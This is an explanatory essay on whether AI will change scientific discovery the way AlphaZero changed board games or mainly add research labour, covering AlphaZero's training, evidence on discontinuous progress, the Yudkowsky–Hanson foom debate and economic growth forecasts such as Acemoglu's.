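# Will AI transform discovery as AlphaZero transformed games, or act like extra workers?

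## What are the two pictures of AI and discovery?

Discovery in science and technology has always depended on how many people do research, how skilled they are and what tools they have. AI systems now contribute results of their own in fields such as mathematics and software security. AI researchers and economists disagree about how much this will change the pace of discovery, and much of the disagreement comes from two different pictures of what an AI system that does research is.

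One picture comes from games. In 2017 AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself (self-play), and within hours or days it surpassed the best existing programs. People who hold this picture expect something similar across science, with AI making discoveries that adding more human researchers could not have produced. In the other picture, which comes from economics, AI systems join research as extra workers or make existing workers more productive, but the basic structure of the research process stays the same. A very large number of extra workers could still do a great deal very quickly.

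### The case for each

David Silver, AlphaZero's lead author, makes the boldest case for extending its method in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns from text that people wrote and then, in many cases, from people's ratings of its answers. If raters cannot see that a strategy is good, they mark it down and the system learns to avoid it. Silver and Sutton argue that human judgement therefore limits what the system can learn. They would replace raters' opinions with measured consequences, such as exam results for a tutoring system, or tensile strength in a simulator for a system that looks for stronger materials.

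Silver and Sutton illustrate the ceiling with a thought experiment. An AI that learned to reason from the people of 1,000 years ago might have approached a physical problem in theistic terms, and one that learned from the people of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. More copies of either system would have produced more reasoning of the same kind. But people got past both ways of thinking by making hypotheses and running experiments. So the thought experiment is an argument against AI that imitates people, but not much of one against simply having more people who experiment. For the AlphaZero picture to hold, a system that learns from experience must also make discoveries that human researchers do not. Silver and Sutton rely on the games for this, because AlphaZero found new strategies that changed how people play chess and Go.

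They expect such systems to produce new materials and drugs "at an unprecedented pace". But they concede that AlphaZero and its relatives never moved from simulated problems with one precisely defined reward to the open-ended problems of the real world, and that new drugs will still need trials, which take time. Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue the idea at Ineffable Intelligence, a London startup he founded that aims to build a superintelligence that discovers the foundations of knowledge for itself, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*.

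Language models fall between the two pictures. In *Knowledge-Creating LLMs*, Cunningham (2026) distinguishes models that share knowledge from models that create it. Models that share knowledge are trained on human judgement and rarely get beyond what some expert already knows, while those that create it are trained against an outside source of truth and can discover things nobody knew. Cunningham treats this distinction as a continuum along which the technology has begun to move.

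The extra-worker picture also has a bold version. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has written of a "country of geniuses in a data center". Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, take this to mean millions of systems at least as capable as the brightest people, each working 10 to 100 times faster than any human. Amodei also predicts that AI will fit the progress human biologists would have made in 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10. This prediction fits the extra-worker picture because it describes progress that humans would have made themselves, only about ten times sooner.

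Economists have good reason to like the picture of AI as extra workers. Trammell and Korinek define artificial general intelligence as the ability to perform all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. A system that meets this definition can replace a person in an equation about cognitive work without adding a new term. A second reason comes from the economist Ben Jones, whose work Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek summarise. He argues that even unlimited intelligence would have to wait for physical experiments, for regulators and for people to adopt what it invents. If those are the limits, they apply to human and AI researchers alike.

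### What it means for a process to keep its shape

A production function is an equation that gives output from inputs. Take a small economy with 100 workers and 100 machines, where

output = A × √(machines × workers).

A stands for total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. When A is 1, output is 100. If A doubles, the same people and machines produce 200.

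If the number of workers doubles to 200, output rises only to about 141, because each worker has fewer machines to work with. Output is the same if there are still 100 people but a new technology lets each do the work of two, or if 100 AI workers, each as productive as a person, join the original 100. Economists use the term effective labour for the number of workers, human or artificial, weighted by productivity, and it is 200 in all three cases. In the extra-worker picture, AI increases effective labour but leaves the equation for output unchanged.

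A change in the production function itself is something else. Suppose machines come to matter more, so that

output = A × machines^¾ × workers^¼.

With 100 machines and 100 workers, output is still 100, so a statistician looking at that year alone would notice nothing. But doubling the machines now raises output to 168, while doubling the workers raises it only to 119. The old square-root equation gave 141 in both cases, so anyone who kept using it would mispredict later changes in output.

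Statisticians calculate TFP as the part of output that the counted inputs do not explain. In the first equation, if AI doubles the effective labour of 100 people working with 100 machines, output rises to 141. A statistician who still counts 100 workers and 100 machines will record a 41 per cent rise in TFP. So a rise in TFP could come from extra workers whom nobody counted, or from a real change in how things work.

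Research has an equation of its own, the idea production function, which gives the growth of technology from the number of researchers and the technology already reached. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, use a simple version in which

new knowledge per year = scientists' productivity × existing knowledge × number of scientists.

With 1,000 scientists and a productivity of 0.00002, knowledge grows by 2 per cent a year. Doubling either the number of scientists or their productivity raises that to 4 per cent. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl would call a lasting rise in economic growth from 2 to 4 per cent transformational. An economist's choice of equation therefore matters a good deal. Daron Acemoglu forecasts that AI will add at most 0.55 per cent to TFP over ten years, and he leaves the idea production function unchanged because he does not expect AI to change the process of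 science in that time.

Tom Cunningham, an economist now at the AI evaluation group METR, observed in 2025 that economists fit their models of AI research to data on human researchers, and that AI may change the production function itself. The numbers in these equations, such as how much a field gains from twice as many researchers or how quickly its ideas get harder to find, describe people, who share textbooks and habits and get tired. In 2016, an analyst could not have predicted AlphaZero by plotting the strength of chess programs against the hours their programmers had put in.

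There is some evidence that the idea production function can change. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) estimated this function for deep learning, the method behind most current AI, in two computer vision tasks. It found research there notably more capital-intensive than ordinary research and development, which is the kind of shift the ¾ and ¼ above represent. This is still much less than the change AlphaZero made, since research can rely more on computers while looking for the same kinds of ideas. Cunningham's objection also doesn't establish whether estimates from human research are too high or too low for AI. They might be too low in a field where AI can practise easily, and about right in one where AI has to wait for clinical trials like everyone else.

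### Helping a worker, taking over a task, adding a worker

AI "doing research" can mean several different things. Suppose a laboratory has ten chemists who each work 40 hours a week, and each project takes 20 hours of design and 20 hours of testing. The laboratory finishes ten projects a week, and AI could double that in at least three ways.

| What AI does | Projects a week at first | With ten times the speed-up, or ten times the AI workers | The same, after the human chemists leave |
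|---|---|---|---|
| Makes each chemist twice as fast at both tasks | 20 | 200 | 0 |
| Takes over design completely | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Joins as ten AI chemists who can do both tasks | 20 | 110 | 100 |

At first, nobody could tell the three cases apart by looking at the laboratory's output. Making each chemist faster is labour augmentation. Each worker counts as more than one, but total output still depends on how many people there are. Taking over design is automation. It frees the chemists for testing, which then limits output however good the design software becomes. Only adding AI workers would make output independent of the number of people, and those workers would have to do the whole job, including the bench work.

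Real tools mix these cases. Fourie (2026) points out in *AI and the Research Team* that AI both lets a laboratory take on more work and does work its researchers used to do. Economists choose among the cases by what they expect people to remain good at. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl expect human judgement to stay indispensable in parts of science for at least the next ten years or so, and therefore treat AI mainly as augmentation. AI systems are also hard to count as workers. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) argue in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* that on a given problem one AI agent can be worth one person but two agents are worth less than two people, because the second agent can reach only what the first could reach.

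All three rows of the table fit the extra-worker picture, since a project still consists of 20 hours of design and 20 of testing, whoever does the work. Automation is the borderline case because it changes how much people and machines each contribute, but the list of tasks stays the same. In the AlphaZero picture, AI would propose a compound that no chemist would have considered, or find a route that makes most of the testing unnecessary. A count of projects per week would not show that a compound was one no chemist would have considered.

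### Three places where a jump could happen

A jump could come in what AI can do, in the rate of discovery, or in economic output. Writers often switch between these meanings without saying so. AlphaZero was a jump in ability at chess, but nobody expects it to have measurably raised economic output.

AI can have an ability for some time without speeding up the field it applies to. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) counts as a discovery any advance in public knowledge, including inventions and faster algorithms. By August 2026, AI had contributed to finding software vulnerabilities, to mathematics and to optimisation. The discovery of vulnerabilities had sped up sharply and mathematics somewhat, but the pace of optimisation records showed no clear change. AI companies can keep their best algorithms secret, which may explain part of the gap.

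Discovery can also grow faster than economic output. A promising drug earns nothing until it has passed its trials, and most theorems never earn anything. Some gains may also be missing from the statistics. Diane Coyle and John Poquiz, whose work Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek summarise, argue that GDP misses free digital goods and many improvements in quality. Output could also jump without faster discovery if AI took over ordinary work in offices and factories. The research group Epoch AI expects most of the gain to come that way, as it argues in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*.

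Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, describes a chain that runs from what AI can do, to how much it helps its users, to who adopts it, to what they use it for, and finally to wages, hiring and growth. Cunningham found that in October 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected rapid progress in AI but fairly flat economic figures. They seem to expect much of the effect of AI progress to be lost before it reaches the economy, though Cunningham adds that the flat forecasts may partly reflect averaging over people who disagree.

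### Discontinuous and fast are different claims

A discontinuity is a sudden jump worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. Fast progress is a high rate of improvement. Suppose a technology scores 100 and gains one point a year. In one future, it jumps 20 points overnight and then goes back to gaining one point a year. In another, it never jumps, but it gains five points a year from then on. After one year, the scores are 121 and 105. After five years, both are 125. After ten, they are 130 and 150.

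Statisticians can look separately for a one-time jump and a lasting acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* includes a curve that allows both a shift in level and a change in slope at the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The distinction also divides theories of AI research. Cunningham and Shetty note that the standard models, in which AI either multiplies human researchers or replaces them, imply a lasting acceleration. In their own model, each new generation of AI quickly makes the advances it can, and progress then returns to its old rate. They add that frequent releases could make a series of such jumps look like smooth progress.

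Amodei forecasts fast but not discontinuous progress in biology. The AlphaZero picture allows a large jump in one field and hardly any progress in the next. Even an intelligence explosion, in which AI that does AI research keeps accelerating AI progress, would not show which picture is right, because enough ordinary extra researchers might set one off.

The two pictures differ on whether AI's work can be converted into human researcher-years. If AI amounts to extra workers, its contribution to a field equals some number of researcher-years, and a large enough human workforce would have made the same discoveries in time. Progress should follow effective labour, with returns diminishing about as they have for people. If the AlphaZero picture is right, AI will produce results that no believable number of researcher-years could. These should turn up away from where the experts were looking, and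 some may look like mistakes at first. They should also cluster in fields that have a verifier (an automatic check of whether an answer is right or how good it is) and room to improve on the best human performance. Some fields may have very little such room. Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* gives the examples of choosing where to have lunch and recommending films.

The two pictures are hard to tell apart at the time, because a new result that people would have reached in fifty years looks much like one they would never have reached. Better clues are whether AI's results continue research people were already pursuing, and whether a second thousand AI researchers adds about as much as a second thousand people would.

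## What did AlphaZero do, and why did it work?

AlphaZero grew out of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international Go titles, four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing. In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games and started from random play. AlphaZero, a more general version of the same program, followed two months later.

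### The network and the search

The program has two main parts, a neural network that evaluates a position at a glance and a search that looks ahead from it.

The network takes the position on the board and gives two outputs. The first is a probability for each possible move. The second, the value, is a number between −1 and 1 that predicts the result for the player to move, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Before training, the network's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its outputs) are random, so both outputs are useless.

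The search explores possible continuations of the game, and during training AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move. Each simulation follows one line of play until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates this position once, and the program averages the value into its record for every move along the line.

At each step of a simulation the program has to pick a move to follow. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the AlphaGo Zero paper, give the rule. The program takes the move with the highest score, where

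score = Q + c × P × √(visits to all moves) ÷ (1 + visits to this move).

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through the move. P is the probability the network assigns to the move, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

Suppose c is 1 and the search has run 100 simulations from the current position. Move A has a probability of 0.5, an average value of 0.20 and 79 visits, so its score is 0.20 + 0.5 × 10 ÷ 80, or about 0.26. Move B has a probability of 0.1, an average value of 0.10 and 4 visits, so its score is 0.10 + 0.1 × 10 ÷ 5, or 0.30, and the next simulation goes to B. If that simulation reaches a bad position worth −0.40, B's average falls to 0, its score drops to about 0.17 and the search goes back to A. If the position is worth 0.60, B's average rises to 0.20 and it gets more visits. As visits accumulate, a move's score depends less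 on the network's first guess and more on what the search finds.

After the last simulation, the program counts how many simulations started with each move. If 560 of the 800 started with one move, that move's share is 0.7. In training, the program usually plays a move with a large share but sometimes tries others so that its games vary.

### How the program learns from its own games

The program plays both sides of each game. For every position it stores the search's shares, which are written π, and the final result for the player to move, z. Training then adjusts the network to reduce a quantity called the loss:

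loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + a small penalty on large weights.

Here v is the value the network predicted, p is its move probabilities, and the sum runs over all the moves. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. If there were two legal moves, and the network gave them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 while the search gave them shares of 0.7 and 0.3, the second term is about 0.79. It would fall to its minimum of 0.61 if the network's probabilities matched the search's shares. The penalty keeps the network from fitting its training games too closely.

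The network learns to predict which move the search will choose and who will win. This makes the program stronger because the search usually picks better moves than the network would alone. The search checks the network's initial evaluation against later positions, which are easier to evaluate because they are closer to the end of the game. Once the network can predict the search's choice without searching, the next search can start from that prediction. It then spends fewer simulations on poor moves and finds better ones, which become the next training targets. The network's predictions of who will win also improve because it now learns from the results of stronger games.

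The rules, which determine who has won, are the only outside information in this loop. A new network can first learn to evaluate positions near the end of a game, where the side that should win often does, even with weak play. A search that starts a few moves earlier can then reach positions the network evaluates well, so the network can learn to evaluate earlier positions too, working back towards the opening. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero grabbed stones like a human beginner. After 19 hours it was using basic ideas about territory and about which groups of stones will survive, and after 70 hours it played balanced games with several fights going on at once. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes each round as a small improvement.

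A round of self-play training isn't guaranteed to improve the network. AlphaGo Zero therefore used a new network to generate games only if it beat the old one in more than 55 per cent of 400 test games. AlphaZero dropped this test and updated a single network continuously, and it still improved.

Even after long training, the network had not learned everything the search could find. Programmers measure playing strength in Elo points, and a 200-point lead means about a 75 per cent chance of winning. The final AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with five seconds of search per move, but its network was rated 3,055 without search.

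### Training times and match results

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported the first results for AlphaZero. The table shows them alongside those for AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Lee is the version that beat Lee Sedol, and AlphaGo Master is a later one that won 60 out of 60 online games against top professionals. Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs in chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

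| Program | Training time | Self-play games | Opponent | Won, drawn, lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 3 days | 4.9 million | AlphaGo Lee | 100, 0, 0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 40 days | 29 million | AlphaGo Master | 89, 0, 11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28, 72, 0 |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90, 2, 8 |
| AlphaZero, Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero (3 days) | 60, 0, 40 |

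AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and Elmo after less than two. Training was this fast because DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs, Google's specialised chips, to generate the games and another 64 to train the networks. Nine hours on 5,000 chips is about five years on one chip. A person playing ten games of chess a day would need about 12,000 years to play 44 million. Once trained, AlphaZero needed only four TPUs to play, compared with the 48 used by AlphaGo Lee.

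The 2017 chess match put Stockfish at a disadvantage, because it had little memory for storing positions and exactly one minute for every move, easy or hard. The final paper a year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues' *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, reported a rematch in which Stockfish had championship hardware and three hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, drew 839 and lost 6. It also won by large margins against a newer Stockfish and against a version with a strong opening book. It beat Elmo in 91.2 per cent of games in shogi and AlphaGo Zero in 61 per cent in Go. Training for Go now took 13 days, and AlphaZero needed 30 hours to overtake AlphaGo Lee, compared with eight in the first paper.

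AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess by searching more selectively. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 60 million, and still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues also tested whether human games would have helped, by training a second network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero's self-play network did, but it was the weaker player, and AlphaGo Zero passed it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero also did more than learn what humans learn at a faster pace. It found several standard human corner sequences by itself and later replaced some of them with variations that professionals had not known. It was slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn in their first lessons.

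### The conditions that made it possible

The first condition was a complete and exact set of rules. The program used them at every step of the search to work out what position would follow each move and whether the game was over. Even Go's scoring had to be made more exact, because human players often stop before the borders of their territories are settled and agree on the score. DeepMind trained with a stricter system that works for any final position.

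AlphaZero could also try moves quickly, and bad ones did no harm. In chess, it ran all 800 simulations for a move in 40 milliseconds. Since the rules describe the game completely, what worked in simulation was certain to work in a real match. In most of science, a simulator is only an approximation, and a program that searches hard enough may find solutions that work only because of the simulator's errors.

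The rules also acted as a perfect verifier, scoring every game as a win, a loss or a draw without noise or dispute. The result came only at the end, after perhaps a hundred moves or more, but the program could play enough games to learn which positions tended to lead to wins.

Self-play gave AlphaZero an opponent as strong as itself. A beginner who plays only against Stockfish loses every game no matter which moves they choose, so they learn little about which moves are better. When two copies of the same program play, either can win, and slightly better play can change the result. The opponent improves as the program does, so nobody has to design a series of harder exercises.

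Finally, the game had to leave room for better play than humans had achieved. In noughts and crosses, two careful players already draw every game, and no training could improve on that. Go had a lot of room. AlphaGo Zero's final rating was 1,446 points above that of AlphaGo Lee, which had beaten Lee Sedol. With a gap that large, the weaker player should win about one game in 4,000. Chess may have less room left, since AlphaZero and Stockfish drew 84 per cent of their games in the longer match.

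A close fit between the game and the network mattered less. Go suits the kind of network DeepMind used, because a pattern of stones means much the same anywhere on the board. Chess suits it less well, because pawns move in only one direction and a queen can cross the board in one move, but the same design still worked.

### Was it a discontinuity?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden progress in 38 technological trends, from bridge spans to the brightness of lamps, in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). It extended each earlier trend and calculated how many years ahead of schedule a new result came. Ten events clearly broke a trend by more than a century's worth of progress. The first transatlantic telegraph cable put message speed about 2,000 years ahead, and nuclear weapons put the energy released per weight of explosive about 7,000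 years ahead. The group picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so jumps must be rarer in technology as a whole. Some famous advances were not jumps by this measure, such as penicillin, which did not put the fall in American deaths from syphilis even ten years ahead of trend.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no sudden jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate between 1984 and 2018. But its data come from a Swedish rating list that tests programs on standard hardware, and AlphaZero ran on Google's own chips. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) recounts that when a Princeton blog described decades of steady progress in computer chess, readers objected that its graph left out AlphaZero.

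AlphaZero scored about 57 per cent against Stockfish in the 1,000-game match, counting draws as half, which corresponds to a lead of roughly 50 Elo points. The shorter match in 2017 suggests a lead of about 100. The best chess programs had been gaining very roughly 50 points a year, so AlphaZero was perhaps one or two years ahead of the trend, and Stockfish kept improving steadily afterwards. This estimate may understate the gap, because frequent draws compress the ratings of strong chess programs, but the lead was still far less than a century of progress.

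The case for a discontinuity is stronger in Go. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) reports that programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to beyond the best humans. Much of the late progress was rapid. On DeepMind's scale, Crazy Stone, a strong earlier program, had a rating of about 1,900. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in October 2015 had 3,144, and AlphaGo Lee had 3,739 a few months later. AlphaGo Master reached 4,858 by January 2017.

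All three of those AlphaGo versions had started by learning from human games. AlphaGo Zero, which used none, was rated 327 points above Master, so most of the leap in Go came before DeepMind gave up human data. The leap was also partly foreseen. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted that programs would pass the best humans in about four years, which was only a year too early. The trend then slowed, so a forecaster in 2014 would probably have expected a longer wait.

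The jump may disappear when progress is measured against computing power instead of time. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Between random play and perfect play, strength rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, the amount of calculation used in training. A program with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three. Jones had wondered whether there would be sudden spikes in strength, which might mean that a program had hit on a key insight, but found none. Results on small boards also predicted results on larger ones.

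Jones warned that this smooth rise in strength might be peculiar to Hex, which has very simple rules. But Neumann and Gros later trained AlphaZero programs on Connect Four and Pentago, and strength again rose regularly with compute (*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, 2022). According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), the pattern is regular enough for researchers to choose the best network size for a given amount of compute before training.

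Jones's curves do have a flat part at the bottom, where training gives no improvement over random play. The compute needed to get past it rises about fourfold with each step in board size, and about 4,000-fold from 3×3 to 9×9. A programmer with slightly too little compute would have concluded that the method did not work, while one with ten times as much would have seen it work well. A similar threshold may help explain why self-play in Go produced only weak amateurs for years. DeepMind had a better method and also used far more compute than earlier programmers could, so an improvement that was smooth as compute increased appeared as a sudden jump in playing strength over time.

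Jones mentions a toy model that gives the same odds. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins, so a player with twice the compute wins two times out of three. Jones suggests that a Hex program may in effect have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, though the match could be a coincidence. If the suggestion is right, AlphaZero fits the extra-worker picture better than its reputation suggests. It surpassed human play by making an enormous number of attempts that each took little compute, with regularly diminishing returns. But one network was trained on all 44 million chess games, whereas human players who had played that many games between them would each have learned mostly from their own.

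AI Impacts remains unconvinced that AI is more likely than other technologies to make a large jump, though its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* calls this an open question. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes a counterargument that AlphaGo contained very little new technique compared with earlier AI and still broke the trend in Go. Gradual progress in techniques therefore doesn't guarantee gradual progress in results. The record in Go supports that, at least for a single task that had received little investment.

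### Superhuman programs that lose to odd strategies

Some years after AlphaZero, researchers trained programs solely to beat superhuman Go programs similar to it. The attacking programs found strange strategies that won most of the time, even though they would have lost ordinary games to human amateurs. People could learn some of these strategies and win with them too.

The weakness is that a program that plays only against copies of itself mostly meets positions that its own style of play produces, so its evaluations of other positions can be badly wrong. Elo ratings do not reveal this because, as Jones points out, they assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C, which fails completely in rock-paper-scissors. "Superhuman" therefore describes how these programs do against normal opponents. A research system trained in a similar way could have similar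 gaps. A verifier would reject its wrong answers, but would not help if the system misjudged a good line of work and never tried it.

### What Yudkowsky and Hanson made of it

Since 2008 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had been arguing about "foom", their name for an intelligence explosion inside a single AI system that would leave everyone else far behind within weeks or even hours. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, written in October 2017.

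Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero was evidence against Hanson's view of AI progress. As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson expected AI to advance slowly and on a broad front, because each field would need its own accumulated knowledge and special components from many companies. A single laboratory had built AlphaGo Zero from a simple design, and the program played better because it did not use centuries of human Go knowledge. Go programs had also gone in about two years from having no real chance against a professional to playing far better than any human, without any AI improving its own design. Yudkowsky admitted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo was not a general AI, but he still thought it was informative about the speed of progress.

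Hanson replied that he had never doubted that AI could advance quickly at a narrow task, only that one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as wide as the whole economy. Computer science has long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular things, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as a welcome addition to them. But most practical problems need complicated combinations of tools, where the details matter more than any one design. Hanson argued that one more tool is hardly evidence about whether a few tools will eventually be enough.

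Yudkowsky's point about human knowledge holds up well for knowledge of Go. The network trained on expert games lost to the one trained by self-play, and AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Master, which had started from human games. But AlphaGo Zero depended on what people had learned about machine learning. Its tree search came from earlier Go programs, and its type of network came from image recognition. In DeepMind's tests, switching to the new type of network and combining AlphaGo's two networks into one each added about 600 Elo points. This looks more like the gradual accumulation Hanson had in mind, although the result was a simpler program.

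AlphaZero's success in chess and shogi soon weakened the objection that its method worked in only one game. With almost the same settings, the method beat specialised programs that people had refined for decades. It worked across games with exact rules and a clear winner, but DeepMind had to train a separate network for each game, and a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) notes. Hanson's comparison with a sorting method fits this combination of a general method and narrow programs rather well.

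DeepMind's lead in the method did not last either. By 2021 Jones could train a program to play 9×9 Hex perfectly in under three hours on a single graphics card. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which scores the predictions both men made between 2008 and 2013, puts Hanson slightly ahead overall. Hanson expected AI developers to settle on similar designs and share improvements, and they largely did. Yudkowsky expected clever algorithms to matter much more than computing power, but most progress since 2012 has needed both.

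Hanson did worse on timing. He had estimated that, at past rates of progress, AI as broad as the human economy might take centuries. The AI systems of 2026 are much broader than that estimate implied, and most of them use a single type of network rather than many specialized tools. But much of their breadth comes from human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did not use.

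Yudkowsky also foresaw that people who expect slow progress could argue that even a very fast thinker would be slow to learn many facts about the real world, because those facts have to come from observation. He called this a new assumption and asked people to watch for evidence against it. AlphaGo Zero could not provide that evidence, because everything a Go player could need to know follows from the rules.

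## What happens in growth models when AI adds workers?

Economists model AI's effect on growth in two main ways. AI can make existing goods and services cheaper to produce, or it can add to the research that produces new technology. Agrawal and colleagues use this difference to explain why two leading growth economists disagree. Daron Acemoglu of MIT studies how machines take over workers' tasks, and he expects small gains from AI over ten years. Charles Jones of Stanford studies the production of ideas. In 2024 he considered what would follow if AI raised growth to 10 per cent a year, though his later work is more cautious. In both kinds of model, AI does work that people do now, and the forecast depends heavily on how much of that work it does.

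### Acemoglu's forecast

In the task model, production consists of many tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. A worker or a machine can do each one, and firms pick whichever costs less. AI lets machines take over some tasks and helps people do others faster. Both changes make these tasks cheaper, so the economy can produce more with the same resources.

For small changes, Hulten's theorem gives the total rise in TFP as the affected tasks' share of output times their average cost saving. If bookkeeping accounts for 10 per cent of output and becomes 20 per cent cheaper, TFP rises by 2 per cent.

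Acemoglu applied the rule to AI in a 2024 paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. An online calculator from his university, MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, lists his inputs. The tasks that AI could do or help with make up about 20 per cent of output. Acemoglu assumes that firms will find AI profitable in 23 per cent of these within ten years, so AI affects 4.6 per cent of output. In those tasks it saves 27 per cent of labour costs. Labour accounts for 53.5 per cent of what the tasks cost, so their total cost falls by 14.4 per cent. Then

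rise in TFP = 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%.

That gain is for the whole decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then lowered the ten-year estimate to at most 0.55 per cent, because most studies of AI at work have looked at easy, well-defined tasks and he expects smaller savings on hard ones. GDP would rise a little more than TFP, by up to 0.9 per cent, because higher productivity encourages investment.

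The result depends most on the 4.6 per cent figure. Even if AI did all the labour in those tasks at no cost, the same formula would give a gain of only about 2.5 per cent. To forecast a large effect, an economist has to assume that AI will spread to much more of the economy.

In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula with higher inputs and got a gain ten times as large as his. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, uses a similar formula to work through three scenarios for 2030.

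| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues: modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of output or tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those where firms use it | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Rise in TFP | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |

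Korinek and colleagues measure savings in logarithms, so a saving of 0.80 means that costs fall by about 55 per cent. The inputs are multiplied together, so moderate disagreements about each lead to very different forecasts. Investment then adds to the gains. In the extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32 per cent higher than it would be without AI and is growing by 15 per cent a year. Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities for the scenarios, but they asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI. The median answers were close to the substantial scenario, in which GDP is about 8 per cent higher.

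Some critics thought Acemoglu's number was too low. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post about the first draft, pointed out that the draft's forecast of 0.71 per cent was the total for ten years. The blogger would have found a rise of 0.71 percentage points plausible. If that meant an extra 0.71 points of growth every year, TFP would be about 7 per cent higher after a decade, close to Aghion and Bunel's figure.

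Other critics object to what Acemoglu left out. Because he leaves the idea production function unchanged, the forecast contains no gains from new discoveries. It also covers only the uses of AI described in its inputs, which date from before AI systems could work alone on long tasks. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a paper about AI's whole economic impact cannot dismiss research in one sentence, and that productivity growth could double if research merely came to rely more on computing, as deep learning does. This is a fair criticism of the paper's scope, but it doesn't show that the estimate for ordinary production is wrong.

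Acemoglu has kept to his forecast. In April 2026 he rejected predictions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that automation would be widespread within a few years (Hemmadi (2026), in *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects*). In June he repeated the figure of 0.55 per cent to Fortune and said that firms would profitably automate only about 5 per cent of tasks in the near term (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). He added that very large gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", which he doubts is near. He sees more promise in AI that lets workers do things they could not do before.

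By October 2026 Acemoglu was calling AI "potentially very important and transformative" in a series of posts that Gans (2026) collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*. But he suspects that AI companies are building "distorted intelligence", which malfunctions more as people demand more of it. He accepts that AI able to do nearly everything would have a very large effect, so he and the AI companies disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do.

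### Research and the number of researchers

The simple idea production function implies that a fixed number of scientists can keep technology growing at the same rate forever. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by dividing the growth rate of technology by the number of researchers. They call this ratio research productivity, and it would stay constant if the simple function were right.

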